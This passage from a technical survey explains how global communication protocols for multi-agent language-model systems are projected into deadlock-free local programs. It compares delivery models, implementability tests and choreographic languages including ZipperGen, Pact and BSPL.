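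Under peer-to-peer FIFO, renaming one message is enough. If worker 1 sends Delegate instead of Half when it shares a whole task, worker 2 can begin with either a Half from the scheduler or a Delegate from worker 1. Worker 2 leaves any Half from worker 1 in its queue until it has processed the scheduler's Half.

The renamed version still fails with mailboxes. When the scheduler splits the task, worker 1's Half may enter worker 2's mailbox before the scheduler's Half and block it. Worker 2 can now tell which branch it is on, but it can't receive the message it needs. Li and Wies fix this by having the scheduler send worker 1 the message Done after it has sent worker 2 its Half. Worker 1 waits for Done before passing anything on, so the two halves enter the mailbox in the right order. The scheduler could ensure the same order without an extra message by sending to worker 2 before it sends to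 worker 1.

The repaired version still seems to have one problem. When both workers do their own halves, both reply to the scheduler, and their replies can arrive in either order. If the protocol fixes which reply the scheduler reads first, the scheduler's mailbox can get stuck just as the reviewer's did in G1.

### One test for five networks

Li and Wies extend the Coherence Conditions to five delivery models: peer-to-peer FIFO, senderbox, mailbox, one global queue and bag. Send Coherence and No Mixed Choice stay the same because both exclude sends that a role might make in the wrong situation, and a role can always send on a network with unlimited buffers.

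Receive Coherence does depend on the network. In the general version, suppose role q cannot tell two states apart. In the first it should next receive m from p, and in the second it should next receive m′ from r, where the senders or the messages differ. Then, in any continuation from the second state where q has not yet acted and r has sent m′ as its first step, the network must not allow q to receive m from p.

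Unlike the original condition, this one covers two messages from the same sender, because a receiver can take either one first from a bag. Li and Wies give the example of a loop that ends with a closing message, like the planner's items followed by Done. This protocol works on all four networks with queues and fails only with a bag.

The general condition also allows for m′ itself blocking m, and G2 shows how this changes the algorithm. After Fix, the reviewer should get Brief first, so the algorithm checks whether Code could reach the reviewer before Brief. For peer-to-peer FIFO, the list of blocked roles starts with only the reviewer. The planner sends the next message, Go, and is not on the list, so the coder remains free to send Code early and the condition fails. For mailboxes, the list starts with the reviewer and the planner, because anything the planner causes after sending Brief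 must queue behind Brief. Go then adds the coder to the list, so Code cannot arrive before Brief.

These three conditions do not exclude G1, because its problem is unrelated to confusing two branches. Li and Wies therefore add a fourth condition, Prefix Extensibility. Whenever the agents have carried out part of a permitted run in an order the network allows, they must be able to complete that run. With mailboxes, G1 breaks this condition as soon as the coder sends Code first.

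Peer-to-peer FIFO, senderboxes and bags always satisfy Prefix Extensibility, so it needs checking only for mailboxes and the global queue. For these two, it amounts to a design rule. If a role is due to receive a message from one sender and later a message from another, the second sender must not act until it has received the last message in a chain that starts at the first sender or the receiver, after the first message. The Done message provides such a chain in the task scheduler.

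The general conditions also show how the networks compare:

- Every protocol that is implementable in a bag is implementable under peer-to-peer FIFO, and every protocol that is implementable under peer-to-peer FIFO is implementable with senderboxes.
- A protocol is implementable with mailboxes exactly when it is implementable with one global queue, even though the two models allow different runs.

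So for the first three networks, more order does help. Li and Wies conjecture that everything implementable with mailboxes is also implementable under peer-to-peer FIFO. G2 is a counterexample because it works with mailboxes but not under peer-to-peer FIFO. It belongs to the class of protocols they consider, since the planner alone makes its only choice.

### What a buffer has to do

To prove that their conditions are exact, Li and Wies first needed six facts about how a whole network behaves. The machine-checked proof of these facts for senderboxes alone took about 5,000 lines. They then showed that all six follow from eight axioms about inserting messages into a single buffer and removing them. In words, the axioms are:

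- Inserting a message is always possible.
- After someone inserts a message into an empty buffer, the message is available at once.
- Nothing can come out of an empty buffer.
- Inserting a message never makes another message unavailable.
- If a message stays in the buffer, everything that happened after its insertion would also have been possible without it.
- Inserting one message and removing a different one has the same result in either order.
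- The same is true of two copies of one message, provided that a copy was already available.
- If a message was not available before, inserting it and later removing it leaves the buffer as if neither had happened.

FIFO queues and bags both satisfy the axioms. The axioms do not restrict which agents share a buffer, so the conditions are also exact for mixed networks, such as one where two agents use an ordered stream and the rest exchange unordered notifications.

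The first axiom excludes buffers with limited space, the second excludes buffers that lose messages, and the last excludes buffers that duplicate messages. Until the servers remove duplicates, the theory therefore doesn't cover the web deployment in which the coder received Draft twice. It also doesn't cover causal delivery, because causal delivery is not a layout of independent buffers.

For finite protocols with sender-driven choice, deciding implementability is co-NP-complete on all five networks. The problem remains co-NP-complete if every choice also has a single receiver, as in the global types described earlier, although this restriction makes protocols easier to project.

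### Testing 42 protocols

Li and Wies built the conditions into a tool called Sprout(A), which extends an earlier checker for peer-to-peer FIFO. The user chooses one of the five networks, and the tool passes the conditions to a logic solver. Because it accepts protocols with unlimited data, for which the problem is undecidable, the solver sometimes finds no answer. Li and Wies allowed it 15 seconds per query on a laptop. Counting the verdicts in their results gives:

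| Network | Implementable | Not implementable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-to-peer FIFO | 28 | 12 | 2 |
| Senderbox | 31 | 10 | 1 |
| Mailbox | 18 | 24 | 0 |
| One global queue | 18 | 24 | 0 |
| Bag | 15 | 26 | 1 |

Of the 28 protocols that passed for peer-to-peer FIFO, 10 failed with mailboxes, including *TwoBuyer*, a standard example in the session-types literature. Moving such a protocol from separate channels to one inbox per agent could introduce a deadlock even if no agent's program changed. Eight protocols failed with mailboxes but worked in a bag, which imposes no order on messages.

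These proportions are weak evidence about protocols in general, because Li and Wies included many examples that they expected to fail and wrote five specifically to show differences between the networks. Most of the examples have two to four roles, and the largest has seven. Li and Wies checked the verdicts on those five and a random selection of the others by hand and found no errors. However, the printed results list *TravelAgency* with two roles, passing for peer-to-peer FIFO and failing for mailboxes. These networks are identical when there are only two roles, so either the number of roles or one of the verdicts must be wrong.

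Because the networks are related, a result for one can sometimes settle the question for another. For one version of a number-guessing game, the solver timed out on peer-to-peer FIFO but found that the protocol works in a bag, so it must also work under peer-to-peer FIFO.

Average checking times ranged from 5.8 seconds for senderboxes to 12.6 seconds for bags, excluding protocols on which the solver timed out. A designer who has not chosen a network therefore usually has time to check all five delivery models.

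### Starting from synchronous communication

Di Giusto and colleagues do not require sender-driven choice, because they want to include protocols like their version of MQTT, a system for publishing messages through a broker. Two clients may each publish at any time, through separate threads of the broker, so no single role decides what happens next, but the protocol is still realisable.

If a protocol is realisable on a network that allows all synchronous runs, it is also realisable under synchronous communication. The synchronous case can therefore serve as a first check. The original task scheduler fails this check because worker 1 can send its Half to worker 2 before the scheduler does, so the protocol is not realisable on any of these networks. Passing the check does not guarantee that a protocol is realisable on an asynchronous network, as G1 and G2 show.

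Even the synchronous case is undecidable in general. It becomes decidable if the designer can also supply a complement, a second global protocol whose charts are exactly the synchronous charts that the first one excludes. Protocols that have a complement are called complementable. The algorithm follows the local machines and the complement side by side. If both can complete the same run, the agents can do something the designer ruled out. It also checks that the agents can still finish, whatever they have done so far.

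Finding the complement of a global protocol is harder than finding that of an ordinary finite automaton. For an ordinary automaton, one gives every state a transition for every input and then swaps the accepting and non-accepting states. In a global protocol, however, messages between two separate pairs of roles can come in either order without changing the chart. If the designer wrote down only one order, swapping the states would produce a "complement" that accepts the other order, which the designer also wanted to allow.

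With at most three roles, any two messages share a role, so the problem disappears and swapping the states works. For sender-driven protocols, Di Giusto and colleagues give a different construction, whose result grows only in proportion to the size of the protocol.

Some protocols have no complement. Suppose p sends k₁ copies of m₁ and then k₃ copies of m₃ to q, while r separately sends k₂ copies of m₂ to s. A finite protocol can allow exactly the charts of this form in which k₁ > k₂ or k₂ > k₃. Among charts of this form, its complement would have to allow exactly those with k₁ ≤ k₂ ≤ k₃. The messages from p to q would then have to satisfy k₁ ≤ k₃, which no finite automaton can ensure when the numbers are unlimited. Nobody knows a general method for deciding whether a given protocol has a complement.

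To extend the result to other networks, Di Giusto and colleagues require the network to be causally closed, meaning that if it allows one order of a chart's events, it allows every order that the chart permits. On such a network, a protocol is realisable exactly when its local machines meet four conditions:

1. Every run they produce has a chart in which each message could have arrived immediately after its sending.
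2. No complete run leaves an orphan message.
3. They can complete every partial run.
4. The protocol is realisable under synchronous communication.

G2 breaks the first condition under peer-to-peer FIFO because the reviewer can read Code before Brief. That could not happen if Brief arrived as soon as the planner sent it.

Given a complement, the synchronous case takes at most polynomial memory (PSPACE), and peer-to-peer FIFO, causal delivery and bags take at most exponential memory (EXPSPACE). Di Giusto and colleagues expect better algorithms to lower these bounds. For sender-driven protocols on networks that both papers cover, Li and Wies's conditions are the better choice because checking them is in co-NP, which lies within PSPACE. The synchronous reduction is useful for causal delivery and for protocols like MQTT.

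Mailboxes are not causally closed. In G1, a mailbox allows the order Brief!, Brief?, Code!, Code? but forbids Code!, Brief!, Brief?, Code?, even though both orders belong to the same chart. The reduction therefore does not apply to mailboxes, and the conditions of Li and Wies apply only if choices are sender-driven. Neither paper provides a test for agents that communicate through mailboxes and may start exchanges independently, as the MQTT clients do.

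## Adding control messages to make a protocol projectable

A designer can often repair a protocol that fails the tests with extra messages, such as the Done message in the task scheduler. Researchers have automated such repairs, and some have built the extra messages into the language, so that every protocol written in it has working local parts.

### Repairing sequences and choices

Lanese and colleagues published an automatic repair in 2013. For a sequence, it adds a role e that waits for the earlier part to end before it lets the later part begin. Alice's booking becomes

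Alice → Bob : Cancel, Bob → e : Received, e → Alice : Proceed, Alice → Carol : Reserve.

Carol can no longer get the reservation before Bob gets the cancellation, whatever order the network delivers messages in. The rental platform could play the role of e. Received and Proceed are private messages, which Lanese and colleagues delete before comparing the repaired protocol with the original.

The repair for choices ensures that one role starts every branch and that the same roles appear in all of them. If a role is missing from a branch, the deciding role sends it a control message there to tell it which branch the group is on. If different roles start the branches, a new role e makes the choice and tells the role that originally started the chosen branch to begin.

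Letting e make the choice can defeat the purpose of having one. In the earlier protocol that begins with either Cancel from the planner or Code from the coder, e would decide which happens, even though it does not know whether the planner still wants the work or whether the coder has finished. The repaired protocol still counts as equivalent to the original because deleting the private messages leaves the same two runs.

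Abdallah, Gotlieb, Hélouët and Jard (2013) worked on the same problem for message sequence charts. Their method searches for the smallest transformation of a chart that makes a single role decide each choice.

### Knowledge of choice

In choreographic programming, a programmer writes one program for the whole group, including each role's own computations, and a compiler projects it to a program for each role. *HasChor* (Shen, Kashiwa and Kuper, 2023) uses a bookseller example to show what can go wrong when a programmer writes each role's program separately. A buyer asks for a price and tells the seller whether it will buy, and if so, the seller replies with a delivery date. If the programmer forgets the line that sends the buyer's "yes", the seller waits for a decision while the buyer waits for a date.

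A single program avoids mismatched sends and receives, but a role can still be unable to tell which branch another has chosen. This literature calls the problem knowledge of choice. Cruz-Filipe and Montesi (2023), in *Now It Compiles!*, give the example of a seller that sends the product if it accepts the buyer's offer and otherwise sends nothing, so the buyer cannot tell a refusal from a slow delivery. The usual solution is for the seller to start each branch by sending the buyer a label, *left* or *right*.

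*A Core Model for Choreographic Programming* (2015) defined a procedure called amendment that adds these labels automatically. For each conditional, it finds the roles whose parts in the two branches the merge operator cannot combine, and makes the deciding role send each of them a label. The paper claimed that the amended program could match the original step by step.

Cruz-Filipe and Montesi discovered that this claim was false when they tried to verify it with the Coq proof assistant. Their smallest counterexample, with its roles renamed, begins with a planner that decides whether it wants a copy of the coder's work:

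- If it does, the coder sends Code to the reviewer and then a Copy to the planner.
- If it does not, the coder only sends Code to the reviewer.

In the original protocol, the coder can send Code before the planner has decided, because the reviewer receives Code in both branches. Amendment puts the planner's label first, so the coder has to wait for the decision. If a language model makes that decision, the wait could last minutes. A different procedure could put the label after Code, but it would have to analyse the contents of both branches.

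Under the corrected theorem, the original and amended programs can still take the same steps, apart from the labels, but possibly in a different order. The Coq proof is about 1,050 lines long. It assumes synchronous communication, so it does not by itself cover agents whose messages may be delayed.

### Broadcasting every decision

Whenever a role evaluates a condition, the Haskell library HasChor sends the result to every role in the program, without checking which roles need it. This makes projection simple enough that the core of the library takes fewer than 150 lines of code.

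HasChor's broadcasts add unnecessary messages. Shen and colleagues program a data store in which a client sends requests to a primary server, and the primary forwards a request to a backup only if it changes the data. The primary checks each request to decide whether to forward it, and this check makes HasChor send the request to everyone. *We Know I Know You Know* (2024) points out that the client then gets back its own request, and the backup receives each change twice. The paper also describes the broadcasts as dangerous for applications that need privacy. If a program branched on a language model's complete plan, HasChor would send the plan to every agent.

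*Portable, Efficient, and Practical Library-Level Choreographic Programming* (2023) likewise criticises HasChor for sending the result to roles that take no part in the conditional. *Chorex* (2025), a choreographic language embedded in Elixir, informs all roles by default but lets the programmer list the recipients. If the list leaves out a role that needs the result, the program does not compile. The simple broadcast is still useful for proofs, and *Mechanizing Choreographic Programs and Hoare Logic with State Transformers* (2026) adopts it in a language formalised in the Lean proof assistant.

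### ZipperGen's language

ZipperGen is the system that Bollig and colleagues built to generate local programs for language-model agents. Its core language has four constructs, which a designer can put in sequence:

- Message: `msg A(x) → B(y)`. Role A sends the value x, and role B stores it as y.
- Action: `act A : y = f(x)`. Role A computes y from x. The function f may be a model call, a tool call or a human decision, and the theory makes no assumption about its result.
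- Conditional: `if c@B then P else Q`. Role B evaluates the condition c and chooses between P and Q.
- Loop: `while c@B do P exit Q`. Role B decides before each round whether to repeat P or leave the loop and continue with Q.

Every conditional and loop has a named decider, and the decider announces each decision. For the conditional above, let R be the set of all roles that appear in P or Q, except B. The projection rule has three cases:

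- B evaluates c, sends the result to every role in R, and continues with its own part of the chosen branch.
- A role in R waits for B's announcement and then follows its own part of that branch.
- Any other role skips the conditional.

Projection needs no merge operator, because each role in R keeps its two parts separate and learns which one to follow. Projection therefore always succeeds. The announcement contains only the value true or false and a tag that identifies the conditional. Ordinary messages cannot carry such tags, so a role cannot mistake data for a decision.

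This excludes the undecidable cases from the language rather than solving them, since a designer cannot write a choice in which either of two roles may act first. The designer would have to rewrite the choice between Cancel and Code as the loop of progress reports described earlier.

ZipperGen also doesn't add messages between the steps of a sequence, so Alice could write her booking in it and still pay for the night at Bob's.

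### A plan that may need review

The planning example from the introduction has four roles. An orchestrator sends the planner a task. If the planner's model decides that the plan needs review, the planner sends it to the reviewer, which sends an approved version to the executor. Otherwise, the planner sends the plan directly to the executor. In both cases, the executor carries out the plan and reports to the orchestrator.

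The executor does not know in advance who will send the plan. A programmer might have it poll the two queues by checking the planner's queue first and, if that is empty, waiting for the reviewer. The following run then deadlocks:

1. The planner decides that the plan needs no review and sends it to the executor.
2. The executor checks the planner's queue before the plan arrives and finds it empty.
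3. The executor concludes that the plan is under review and waits for the reviewer.
4. The plan arrives in the planner's queue, where nobody reads it.

An empty queue may mean that no message is coming or only that it is late, so the executor cannot use it to infer the planner's decision. ZipperGen avoids the mistake with two control messages, one to the executor and one to the reviewer:

| Role | Local program |
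|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Send Task to the planner. Wait for Result from the executor. |
| Planner | Receive Task. Write the plan and decide about the review. Announce the decision to the executor and reviewer. Send Plan to the reviewer or to the executor. |
| Reviewer | Wait for the announcement. If there is a review, receive Plan, review it and send Approved to the executor. Otherwise stop. |
| Executor | Wait for the announcement. Receive Approved from the reviewer or Plan from the planner. Carry out the plan and send Result to the orchestrator. |

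The orchestrator gets no announcement because it appears in neither branch. HasChor would inform it too.

The control messages are convenient but not strictly necessary here. The protocol would pass the exact test without them, with an executor that can wait for either sender. But the announcement also lets the reviewer stop when no plan is coming.

ZipperGen also sends the decision to roles that behave the same way in both branches. If the executor always received the plan from the planner, amendment would not send it a label, but ZipperGen would still make it wait for the decision. In a related example on ZipperGen's website, *Global workflows for LLM agents*, an editor either sends a tweet to the user or returns it to the writer for revision. ZipperGen notifies the writer of an approval even though the writer has nothing left to do.

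### One announcement per round

Suppose the planner tosses a coin before each round of a loop. If it lands heads, the coder sends the planner a Sample and the loop repeats. If it lands tails, the loop ends and the coder sends the reviewer a Report.

The coder needs the result of every toss, because each one determines what it must send next. A single announcement at the start would not be enough, since the number of heads is not yet known. The coder also cannot treat a missing announcement as tails, because the announcement may just be late. The planner therefore announces *true* before each round and *false* at the exit. If the loop ends after k heads, the planner has sent each recipient k + 1 announcements, which averages two for a fair coin.

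The reviewer appears only in the exit part, but ZipperGen still sends it all k + 1 announcements. The extra messages add little overhead when each round of the loop takes several model calls. They matter more if the reviewer is a human or a paid service that has to stay connected throughout.

### What the theorem covers

To state that the local programs are correct, Bollig and colleagues define an operation called erasure, which deletes all control messages from a chart. The correctness theorem has two parts:

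- For every chart that the global workflow allows, the local programs can produce a chart that becomes the same one after erasure.
- Every complete chart that the local programs produce becomes, after erasure, one that the global workflow allows.

A corollary states that the local programs can extend every partial run to a complete one, so no run gets stuck.

The proof is difficult mainly because roles finish each part of a workflow at different times. The planner may already be working on the next task while the reviewer is still waiting for the last announcement. By the *Zipper lemma*, which gives the system its name, the roles that are behind can always finish the earlier part without contradicting anything that has already happened in the later one.

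The theorem compares charts, so the delays that disproved the original claim about amendment do not contradict it. In the example with the optional copy, ZipperGen also makes the coder wait for the planner's decision before it sends Code. Once the announcement is erased, the chart no longer contains this delay, because it does not order the planner's decision relative to the coder's first send. The agents' own records match those of the original workflow, but some orders of events across agents can no longer occur.

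Bollig and colleagues verified the theorem and its supporting lemmas in Lean. The verified correctness theorem explicitly assumes that ordinary messages never carry the reserved tags, but the deadlock result does not need this assumption. The proof covers the mathematical language, not the Python implementation, which is a separate program with the same structure. The implementation is available as an early alpha release from ZipperGen's website, *Python DSL and runtime for structured multi-agent coordination*. The website also describes parallel branches and conditions that depend on the latest known state of another role, which are not part of the core language in the proof.

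The local programs stay small. For a workflow with |P| constructs and n roles, their total size is at most

n|P| + 2(n − 1)|P|.

The first term covers each role's copy of the constructs, and the second covers the announcements. By contrast, the subset construction used in the exact test can produce exponentially many states.

The theorem covers only runs that finish, so it assumes that every loop ends and every model call returns. If the planner's model call never returned, the reviewer and the executor would be left waiting for an announcement. The theorem also requires all agents to run the generated code. An agent that writes its own messages could tell the reviewer that there is no review and tell the executor to wait for one.

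Control messages can themselves be reordered or lost, so the network must be peer-to-peer FIFO and must not lose messages. With mailboxes, the coin-toss loop can deadlock because ZipperGen sends announcements one after another in a fixed order. The coder may learn about tails before the reviewer does, and the coder's Report can then enter the reviewer's mailbox ahead of the announcement and block it. In a bag, the announcement that a loop has ended can overtake an earlier one, just as Done could overtake the last Item.

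### Two models discuss a diagnosis

Bollig and colleagues' main example is a medical workflow in which two language models decide whether a diagnosis, such as sepsis, fits a patient's notes. Each model first assesses the notes without seeing the other's reasoning. The second model then sends its verdict to the first, which checks whether the two verdicts match.

If the two models disagree, they enter a loop that the first model's role controls. In each round, they exchange verdicts and reasons, then reconsider. The second model's role sends its new verdict for another check. The loop ends when the models agree or reach the round limit. The first model's role then sends the user the shared verdict or "unknown".

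With k rounds, the workflow uses 3k + 4 ordinary messages and k + 1 control messages. All the control messages go to the second model's role, because the user takes no part in the loop.

The theorem guarantees that neither model will wait for a message the other won't send. The limit on rounds depends on the ordinary code that counts them. Neither guarantee makes the diagnosis more reliable, because two models can agree on a wrong answer, especially after reading each other's reasons.

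### Workflows that a model writes

When designers do not know in advance which steps a task will need, ZipperGen can let a language model write part of the workflow while the system is running. The model receives the input data, a description of the available workers and a list of actions. ZipperGen checks the resulting workflow, projects it and runs it. By default, the model may only arrange the listed actions in a sequence, but the designer can also permit conditionals, loops or new actions.

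Every well-formed workflow is projectable, so the guarantee against deadlocks also applies to generated workflows. With most earlier methods, the system would have to test each new workflow for implementability before running it.

Bollig and colleagues tried this with a small arithmetic task. The model had to distribute the calculation of

(2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3 / (3 − x)

among three calculators, for x = 2 and x = 3. The second case involves a division by zero, for which the instructions defined the result of the whole expression as 0. Each model made five runs per case and had up to eight attempts per run to write a workflow that passed the checks.

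| Model | Accepted on first attempt | Accepted within eight attempts | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Every accepted workflow ran to completion. The wrong results all came from x = 3, where the workflow replaced only the division with 0 and returned −10. GPT-4.1 made this mistake in four of its five runs for that case, even though all its workflows passed the checks on the first attempt. The experiment is too small to rank the models, which are now old, but it shows that correct coordination doesn't guarantee a correct result.

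Generated workflows can also do harm outside the conversation. ZipperGen gives each one its own roles and no access to the surrounding workflow's variables. But if the designer has listed an action that sends an email or deletes a file, the model may use it at the wrong point.

### Agents with their own interests

ZipperGen's agents follow the workflow because its designer controls their programs. Gopinathan, Feser and colleagues (2026), in *Pact*, consider agents that act for different people and take part only if they expect to benefit. Their language, also called Pact, extends choreographic programming with three constructs:

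- `choose` marks a decision that an agent makes strategically. The seller chooses a price, and the buyer chooses whether to accept it.
- `values` declares what an agent cares about, such as the quality of a book. It does not state how much the agent cares, because an agent would have reason to lie about that.
- `world.choose` marks a fact that no agent decides, such as the quality of the book. Each agent supplies its own beliefs about how likely the possible values are.

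With these additions, a protocol describes a game in the sense of game theory. The buyer still broadcasts its decision so that both sides take the same branch, but the protocol no longer prescribes a rule such as "buy if the price is within budget". Before joining, an agent can add its own beliefs and preferences and calculate whether taking part is worthwhile.

Gopinathan and colleagues built a preliminary solver that calculates how the agents should decide. It gives each agent a model of the other, which may contain a simpler model of the first agent, and so on to a chosen depth. They applied it to a seller who knows a book's quality and a buyer who sees only the price.

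At depth zero, the buyer takes a high price as a strong sign of quality and becomes more likely to accept as the price rises. A seller that anticipates this charges a high price whatever the quality. As the depth increases, the buyer trusts the price less, and its probability of accepting varies less with price. This reproduces part of George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot judge quality become wary of every offer.

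The result shows that a protocol can contain enough information for this kind of analysis. The calculation covers one buyer and one seller, relies on assumed beliefs, and does not show how language models would trade. Gopinathan and colleagues have not yet formally defined Pact's semantics or proved that its translation into games is correct.

The game also includes only the decisions the designer has marked. In the projected bookseller programs, the seller sends the book before the buyer pays. A self-interested buyer could keep the book and never pay, leaving the seller waiting. The Pact version treats the exchange as a single step with no choice inside it, so the solver never evaluates this option.

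## Protocols that rely on information instead of message order

A reviewer with a mailbox can get stuck if it must read the planner's Brief before the coder's Code, because Code may arrive first. The Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL) avoids this by never restricting what an agent may receive. The reviewer accepts Code whenever it arrives, and the designer only requires the reviewer to know both texts before it sends a verdict. A BSPL protocol specifies what an agent must know to send each message, and has no "then" or "or" operators.

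Munindar Singh introduced the language in *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming* (2011) and has since developed it with Amit Chopra and Samuel Christie. In his course slides, *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* (2025), Singh explains the motivation for it, which is that instructions about what happens next suit a single program, but independent parties do not control each other and can only exchange information.

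### The parts of a protocol

A BSPL protocol has roles, parameters and message schemas. A parameter is a named piece of information, such as a price. A message schema gives a message's name, sender, receiver and parameters. The protocol below combines two examples from *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023). RFQ stands for "request for quotes", and // marks a comment.

```
Purchase
roles Seller, Buyer
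parameters out ID key, out item, out price, out done   // results of a purchase

Buyer → Seller: RFQ[out ID key, out item]   // asks for a price
Seller → Buyer: Quote[in ID key, in item, out price]   // makes an offer
Seller → Buyer: Rescind[in ID key, in item, in price, out rescinded]   // withdraws the offer
Buyer → Seller: Buy[in ID key, in item, in price, nil rescinded, out done]   // accepts it
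Buyer → Seller: Reject[in ID key, in price, out done]   // declines it
```

An agent knows a parameter once it has sent or received a message that contains its value. The markings in each schema refer to what the sender knows just before sending:

- **in**: the sender must already know the value.
- **out**: the sender must not know a value yet, and sets one by sending the message.
- **nil**: the sender must not know a value, and does not set one.

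The order of the lines has no effect. The seller cannot send Quote before it receives RFQ, because it would not know the ID or the item. The buyer cannot send both Buy and Reject, because each sets *done*.

The word "key" marks the parameter that identifies an enactment, which is one run of the protocol. Within an enactment, every parameter has at most one value, which never changes. If an RFQ has ID 10 and the item "ball", a Quote for a hat with ID 10 is invalid, but one with ID 11 belongs to another purchase. A buyer can therefore have many purchases open at once and receive the quotes in any order. Keys can also have several parts. In Singh's insurance example, a policy number and a claim request together identify a claim, so one policy can lead to many claims.

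The parameters listed at the top are public, and an enactment is complete when each of them has a value. Here that happens when the buyer sends Buy or Reject. The parameter *rescinded* is private, so a purchase can be complete without it.

### One purchase with two arrival orders

Suppose the buyer asks for a ball under ID 7, and the seller quotes a price of 5 and then withdraws the offer. The seller has to send Quote before Rescind, because Rescind requires a price, but on an unordered network either message may arrive first.

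| Arrival order | Message just received | Buyer now knows | Buyer may send for ID 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote, Rescind | Quote | ID, item, price | Buy or Reject |
| Quote, Rescind | Rescind | ID, item, price, rescinded | Reject |
| Rescind, Quote | Rescind | ID, item, price, rescinded | Reject |
| Rescind, Quote | Quote | ID, item, price, rescinded | Reject |

A message contains the values of both its "in" and "out" parameters, so the buyer can understand Rescind without having seen Quote. The buyer ends up with the same knowledge whichever arrives first, because its knowledge is the union of everything its messages contained.

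The buyer's intermediate actions can still depend on the order in which messages arrive. If Quote arrives first, the buyer may send Buy while Rescind is in transit. Neither agent has broken the protocol, because "nil" restricts only what the sender knows, not what has happened elsewhere. The parties need a separate rule to decide whether that sale counts.

In BSPL, a role's local protocol consists of the message schemas in which it is the sender or the receiver, so projection requires no merging and cannot fail. Fidelity holds by definition, because BSPL defines a protocol's runs as those the agents can produce by following their own parts. The designer still has to check that these runs are acceptable.

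BSPL agents also work on networks that impose stricter message ordering. A mailbox can deadlock a group of agents only when one of them refuses the message at the front, and a BSPL agent never has to refuse a message.

### Checking each message against a history

Each agent, or a program running alongside it, keeps a history of the messages the agent has sent and received. *Langshaw* (2026) reproduces two rules that Singh and Christie published in 2021. K_x p means that role x knows parameter p, and L_x m means that x's history contains message m.

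- **Send:** role x may send m if K_x p holds for every "in" parameter and ¬K_x p holds for every "out" and "nil" parameter. Afterwards, L_x m holds, and so does K_x p for every "out" parameter.
- **Receive:** if L_x m holds for the sender x, the receiver y may get m. Afterwards, L_y m holds, and so does K_y p for every "in" and "out" parameter.

The first rule depends only on the sender's own history for the same key. The second has no condition on what the receiver knows, so messages may arrive in any order. The rules assume that every sender complies, but in practice the program also rejects incoming messages whose values contradict the history.

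Retransmission is harmless because a second copy contains nothing new. When Alice's program resends Reserve after a lost acknowledgement, Carol's history already contains the message. If Carol's confirmation sets a parameter of that booking, she can confirm the booking only once.

This protection works only if the copy has the same key. If an agent retries by writing a new request with a new ID, it starts a second booking, so the messaging program should handle retries, not a language model. Carol's program must also perform any action outside the protocol, such as charging a card, only for the first copy.

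### When two roles can set the same parameter

A protocol is safe if no enactment can give a parameter more than one value. Each agent can guarantee this for the messages it sends itself, but not when another role can set the same parameter. Singh (2012), in *Semantics and Verification of Information-Based Protocols*, gives an example called *Abrupt Cancel*:

```
Buyer → Seller: Order[out ID key, out item]
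Buyer → Seller: Cancel[in ID key, in item, out outcome]
Seller → Buyer: Goods[in ID key, in item, out outcome]
```

After Order has arrived, neither agent knows an outcome, so the buyer can send Cancel while the seller sends Goods. Each message passes its sender's check, and the order now has two outcomes. FIFO channels would not prevent this, because the messages travel in opposite directions. This problem, called nonlocal choice, also occurs in ordinary global protocols. Singh conceded in 2011 that there was "no general solution" to such conflicts, but the designer can check that one role controls which message occurs.

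One repair is to replace Cancel with a request and let the seller alone set the outcome:

```
Buyer → Seller: CancelRequest[in ID key, in item, out request]
Seller → Buyer: Cancelled[in ID key, in request, out outcome]
```

The buyer can send this request at any time, whereas in the earlier repair that used a loop of progress reports, the planner could cancel only after a report. However, the seller may already have sent the goods or may ignore the buyer's request.

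A role can also control the choice indirectly. In the 2012 paper's purchase protocol, the buyer's Reject and a shipper's Deliver both set *outcome*. Deliver requires an address, which the buyer provides in Accept. The buyer can send only one of Accept and Reject, because both set the private parameter *response*. If the buyer rejects the offer, the shipper never learns the address and cannot deliver.

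Without *response*, the protocol is unsafe because the buyer could send both Accept and Reject. Few sensible buyers would do this, but Singh judges a protocol only by what it rules out, not by how agents are expected to behave. This strictness is useful when a language model decides what to send.

*Langshaw*, a later language from the same researchers, automates more of this work. The designer states which role has priority in setting a parameter (called "sayso") and which messages conflict. The method then generates the necessary coordination.

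### Verifying safety and liveness

A protocol is live if the agents can always complete an enactment, whatever messages they have already sent. *Purchase No Ship* is not live. It is the purchase protocol with a shipper, but without the message that gives the shipper the address. The buyer can complete an enactment by rejecting the offer, but after Accept, nobody can set *outcome*, because the buyer can no longer reject the offer and the shipper cannot deliver. *Abrupt Cancel* is live but unsafe.

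An enactment of a live protocol may still fail to finish, because BSPL never requires an agent to send anything and the network may lose messages. To separate these cases from design errors, the liveness test covers only runs in which every message arrives and agents keep sending until no permitted message remains.

Singh tests both properties with a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a way to make a logical formula true. Four formulas describe the protocol:

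- C describes the possible runs. One part of it requires, for example, that the buyer either never receives Quote or receives it after the seller has sent it.
- S states that the agents send two messages that set the same parameter.
- E states that every public parameter gets a value.
- L states that the agents have sent everything they could and every message has arrived, but some public parameter still has no value.

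The protocol is safe exactly when no run satisfies C ∧ S. It is live exactly when some run satisfies C ∧ E and none satisfies C ∧ L. For *Abrupt Cancel*, the solver can find a run that satisfies C ∧ S and contains both Cancel and Goods. This run shows the designer what is wrong.

The paper's formulas are small. *Abrupt Cancel* needs 29 clauses in total, the purchase protocol with a shipper needs 99, and FIPA Request, a standard protocol for software agents, needs 207.

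### Kiko's three rules

Kiko, first presented in 2023, is a programming model for agents that follow BSPL protocols. The programmer writes decision makers, which are functions that choose what to send. A program called the adapter handles the messages and offers each decision maker a set of forms, one for each message the agent may currently send. After a Quote, for example, the buyer's forms for Buy and Reject already contain the known values, and only *done* is blank. If a decision maker completes both forms for the same purchase, the adapter sends neither. A language model could fill in these forms, and the adapter would still block any message that broke the protocol.

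Christie and colleagues describe each agent a by three sets of messages: its history H_a, its incoming messages I_a and its outgoing messages O_a. The system changes only by these rules:

- **Receive:** if a message is in I_a but not in H_a, and passes a check against H_a, the adapter adds it to H_a.
- **Transmit:** if a message in O_x is for agent y, the network may add it to I_y.
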